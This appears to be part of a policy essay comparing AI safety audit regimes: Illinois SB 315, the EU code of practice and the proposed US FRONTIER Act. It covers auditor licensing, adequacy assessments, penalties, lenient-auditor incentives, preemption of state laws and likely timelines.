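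The act's penalties are much larger than Illinois's. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest fine in Illinois. But under the code, outsiders mainly test models and security. The code doesn't require a yearly outside opinion on whether the company kept its promises.

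### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He drew it from a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

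The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides labs by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether it followed the framework. The wording on access, conflicts of interest and the contents of the report closely resembles Illinois's, but the penalty is different. A court could fine a lab up to $1 million for each day of violation, so a lab that refused an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million. It could also face an injunction.

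A very large developer needs this compliance audit and an adequacy assessment as well. It must hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department to assess, on a continuing basis, whether its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards control catastrophic risk acceptably. This covers internal deployment too. The process works as follows:

1. The IVO sends a report to the lab and to the government at the same moment, at least once every six months.
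2. The lab has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab sends the government a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report that.

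These rules would have changed several of the 2026 reviews. OpenAI chose which weeks METR could investigate after the Hugging Face hack. An IVO would have a right to any records reasonably necessary and would have to report every material limit on its work. Anthropic could redact the evidence behind METR's November report, and the only officials who could ask for the rest were British politicians with no power to see it. Under the bill, the Commerce Department and the attorney general could demand the full version. They could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the department would have 30 days to rule on it.

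An IVO would also report emergencies to someone with the power to act. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary is a political appointee and could choose to do nothing. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

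| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act, large labs | FRONTIER Act, very large labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | In force, but voluntary | Bill | Bill |
| What outsiders check | Compliance | Risks of particular models | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | "Adequate" access, information and time | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The same, continuously |
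| Independence | No financial interest in each other | Qualified and independent | No financial interest in each other | Licence requires independence from the AI industry |
| Who gets the report | Public and state, redacted | EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Public and government, redacted | Government in full; public, redacted |
| Highest fine | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
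| Start | January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | A year after enactment | A year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |

### How much risk the bill would accept

An adequacy assessor needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab controls catastrophic risk acceptably if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

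It is good that legislators would decide this rather than auditors, but the rule they chose is strange. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, though most people would be alarmed by a 1% chance of such a disaster. The rule also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. And it would make experts in computer security and deceptive models estimate a product's economic benefits, which they have no special ability to do, so a lab could counter almost any finding by predicting larger benefits.

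A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would be easier to defend, even if auditors could only estimate that probability roughly. The Commerce Department could perhaps move closer to such a limit when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, but it can't replace the act's definition.

### When an auditor would lose its licence

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence for misleading statements, lost independence or obsolete methods, among other reasons. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the lab didn't make those fixes, not because of any flaw in the IVO's own work.

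This exception seems fair, since an auditor shouldn't lose its business because a client ignored a warning. It also rewards an IVO for putting bad news in writing. But IVOs might protect themselves by recommending everything. A report with 300 recommendations would probably mention whatever later went wrong, but it wouldn't help the lab decide what to fix first. The signed opinion in step 3 should limit this, because an IVO that had called the lab's plan adequate couldn't easily blame the lab for following it.

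The threat to revoke a licence matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### Regulatory markets and the search for a lenient auditor

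In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an earlier version of the idea behind IVOs, which they called "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they would achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would monitor them and remove those that failed.

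Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly for this reason. King expects competition to attract former lab engineers and insurance experts to auditing, and argues that no developer will want an auditor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

No developer will want an IVO with a reputation for being slow or strict, and a slow auditor may be slow because it is thorough. Each lab would choose its own IVO, so the pressure that corrupted audits in Gujarat could arise here too. Under the bill, each IVO also proposes its own tests and measures when it applies for a licence. Unless the department sets strict minimum requirements, labs could compare these plans and hire the IVO whose tests they could pass most easily.

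Regulatory markets should work best when the government can count failures. If private regulators supervised self-driving cars, a lenient regulator's clients would soon have too many crashes. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient regulator this way. Suppose a lenient IVO has three clients, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. There is a 74% chance that none of them will cause one in ten years, and the IVO could do good business in the meantime.

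Re-checks would catch the lenient IVO much faster. Suppose the Commerce Department has another IVO repeat one of its assessments each year, and each repeat has only a 20% chance of exposing the leniency. The lenient IVO's chance of surviving ten years then falls to about 8%. The bill lets the department order extra assessments to reproduce or validate findings, but it doesn't require any or say that a different IVO must do them. Changing "may" to "shall" in that clause, and requiring a different IVO, might do more for honesty than all the rules on conflicts of interest.

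A shortage of IVOs would weaken the threat to revoke licences. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four big accounting firms remained. In 2005 American prosecutors decided not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared that only three would be left. If only two IVOs could assess a frontier lab, the department would be very reluctant to revoke either one's licence. Under the bill, Congress's own auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, so legislators should at least have some warning of a shortage.

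Illinois has less protection against lenient auditors. It doesn't license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke if one is too lenient. A lab could also interview five auditors and hire the most lenient without telling anyone about the other four.

### Would a mandate protect the biggest labs?

Audit fees alone are unlikely to hold back new competitors. Some people suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic support audits for that purpose, since large companies often cope with regulation better than small ones. But if a compliance audit costs $500,000 a year, three years of audits would take only 0.15% of the $1 billion that a lab must have spent in that time to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. A very large lab that paid an IVO $5 million a year would spend the same share of its $10 billion. Staff time and legal advice would burden the smaller lab more, though any lab in this group is already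 a big company.

The thresholds may let too many companies escape the duty. King points out that a lab could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still not count as very large, because it had nothing to sell yet. Illinois's revenue test has the same gap. King would apply the duty to any lab that meets either the revenue or the spending test, which seems right, since a model can be dangerous before customers start paying for it.

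The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If labs learn to train equally capable models with less computation, dangerous models could fall outside the law. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua. Requirements based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. Using both kinds of threshold would therefore be sensible.

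A mandate is more likely to protect established auditors, because a small research group may not be able to afford the plans, disclosures and procedures that a licence requires. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. A large firm could hold the licence and hire a group like METR to test for deception, though METR would have to meet the same rules on conflicts and confidentiality.

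### What would happen to state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits, transparency or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Great American AI Act would have overridden more state law, and over 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that part, according to King.

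It is unclear whether Illinois's audits would survive the federal bill. Illinois passed SB 315 before Congress received the bill, which suggests that its obligations aren't new. But a lab could argue that a duty nobody has to meet until 2028 is new, and the courts might take years to decide. SB 315 has a simpler solution, which is to let the state accept compliance with a federal law it considers substantially equivalent.

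A single national rule would spare labs several audits of the same thing. The FRONTIER Act would also require much more than Illinois does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" but described this version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

The ban on state rules has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the adequacy assessments would start only a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the department never licensed one, perhaps because the White House didn't want it to, no very large lab would ever have to undergo an adequacy assessment, and no state could step in with a new law. Congress could fix this by delaying the ban on state audit rules until the first IVO starts work.

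### Legal protection as a reward for certification

Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. McNerney's office doesn't mention any such protection in its description of the final law.

Such a bargain would probably get labs to volunteer for audits, as its supporters can argue, but it would also give them a strong incentive to find somebody willing to issue the certificate. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay $10 billion in damages, an expected cost of $100 million. A certificate that halved its chance of losing in court would be worth $50 million, or 100 times the price of a $500,000 audit. The lab would also have less reason to prevent the harm, and victims could lose their compensation because an auditor had made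 a mistake.

The FRONTIER Act gives the IVO near-total immunity and leaves the lab liable, which is much better. Without that protection, small auditors might refuse to assess the riskiest labs, since a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. Still, the immunity goes too far. A cap on damages would let auditors buy insurance and give them a reason to be careful before anyone revoked their licence.

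### Should the government do the auditing?

Government inspectors don't depend on labs for business, can compel labs to give them access, and already handle classified information. If the FRONTIER Act relies on Commerce officials to judge whether an IVO's methods are adequate, those officials will need much of the auditors' expertise, so there is a case for having them do the audits themselves.

One reason is that supervising auditors takes fewer people than auditing labs directly. A team of ten could study a handful of IVOs' methods and re-check some of their work, but it couldn't continuously assess every lab. Another is that the Commerce Department's testing body has no permanent leader. King notes that the body also lacks the legal authority to regulate, and proposes that Congress fund it to develop measurement methods that officials and private auditors could share. The Great American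 AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the body.

The political risk remains with private auditors, because the FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. A president who disliked an IVO's findings could pressure that official. But the IVO would already have sent its findings to the lab, which would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so an unwelcome report would be harder to suppress than one written by a government agency. Combining private audits with government re-checks therefore looks better than either alone, if Congress pays for enough competent officials.

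### Labs beyond the law's reach

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer doing business in American commerce, so a Chinese lab that sold its models to American companies should be covered. If it had no offices or money in the United States, though, it could ignore an audit order and a fine. The government could try to keep the lab out of the American market but couldn't stop it from training models. The EU would have the same problem with a lab that had no business in Europe.

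Open-weight models are harder still, because an emergency order can stop a lab from hosting a model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a fresh risk assessment, and the lab would then have to publish a report about it at or before the release. The Act doesn't require an auditor to finish first. Releasing weights is irreversible, so requiring the IVO to report beforehand would be worth the delay.

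An audit mandate should cover most of the labs that compete for the same customers, but it doesn't have to cover every lab in the world. Opponents can argue that American audits would only hand an advantage to labs abroad, but in the five-lab game the effect on audited labs depends on how many labs the law covers. If it covers four of the five, each audited lab still gains 1.25 compared with no audits. If it covers only three, each audited lab loses 0.5, because it has two unaudited rivals and fewer labs contribute to the shared benefit. These figures leave out the public's gain from safer labs, which could justify the law even then.

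### When could federal audits start?

In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to work on the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

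Democrats then won both houses in the November elections, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres had mattered a lot to more than half of voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the form of federal action on AI is still unclear and that the states may move faster. The FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who prefers voluntary pledges, could veto it.

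Even if the bill passed quickly, audits would be slow to arrive. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August and the first compliance audits by March 2028, two months after Illinois's duty begins. If the department licensed the first IVO at the end of 2027, very large labs would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. The first IVO report might then not arrive until the middle of 2029, when the frontier models of 2026 will be long out of date.

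Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will begin too late unless labs record events as they happen. The bill requires labs to keep audit reports and supporting material, but it doesn't specify which logs they must create. Congress could require those logs immediately, without waiting for auditors, so that the first IVOs would have two years of evidence to examine.

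### The costs that remain

A mandate removes the disadvantages of being audited when rivals are not. If every leading lab has to publish an audit, a fault they all share no longer looks like one lab's failure, and customers can compare reports. A lab whose engineers spend a month with an auditor knows that its rivals' engineers are doing the same. Delay matters less too, partly because neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires a lab to wait for an auditor before releasing a model. That makes the audits less burdensome but also means they may find a danger only after the public has the model.

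A legal duty to be audited would leave other problems in place. Each lab would still have to show its secrets to outsiders, and the risk of leaks may grow if several rivals hire the same IVO because there are so few. An audit report can still help someone sue the lab, though rivals could no longer gain an advantage by never having checked. The law would also do nothing to limit the industry-wide loss of customers if audits showed that no lab can control its agents.

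A mandate also removes the signal a lab sends by volunteering for an audit, as compulsory audits did for private companies in Britain. A lab that wants to prove it is safer would have to volunteer for something beyond the legal minimum, such as unredacted reports to a parliamentary committee or a second team of auditors. It would again be going first and bearing the extra burden alone.
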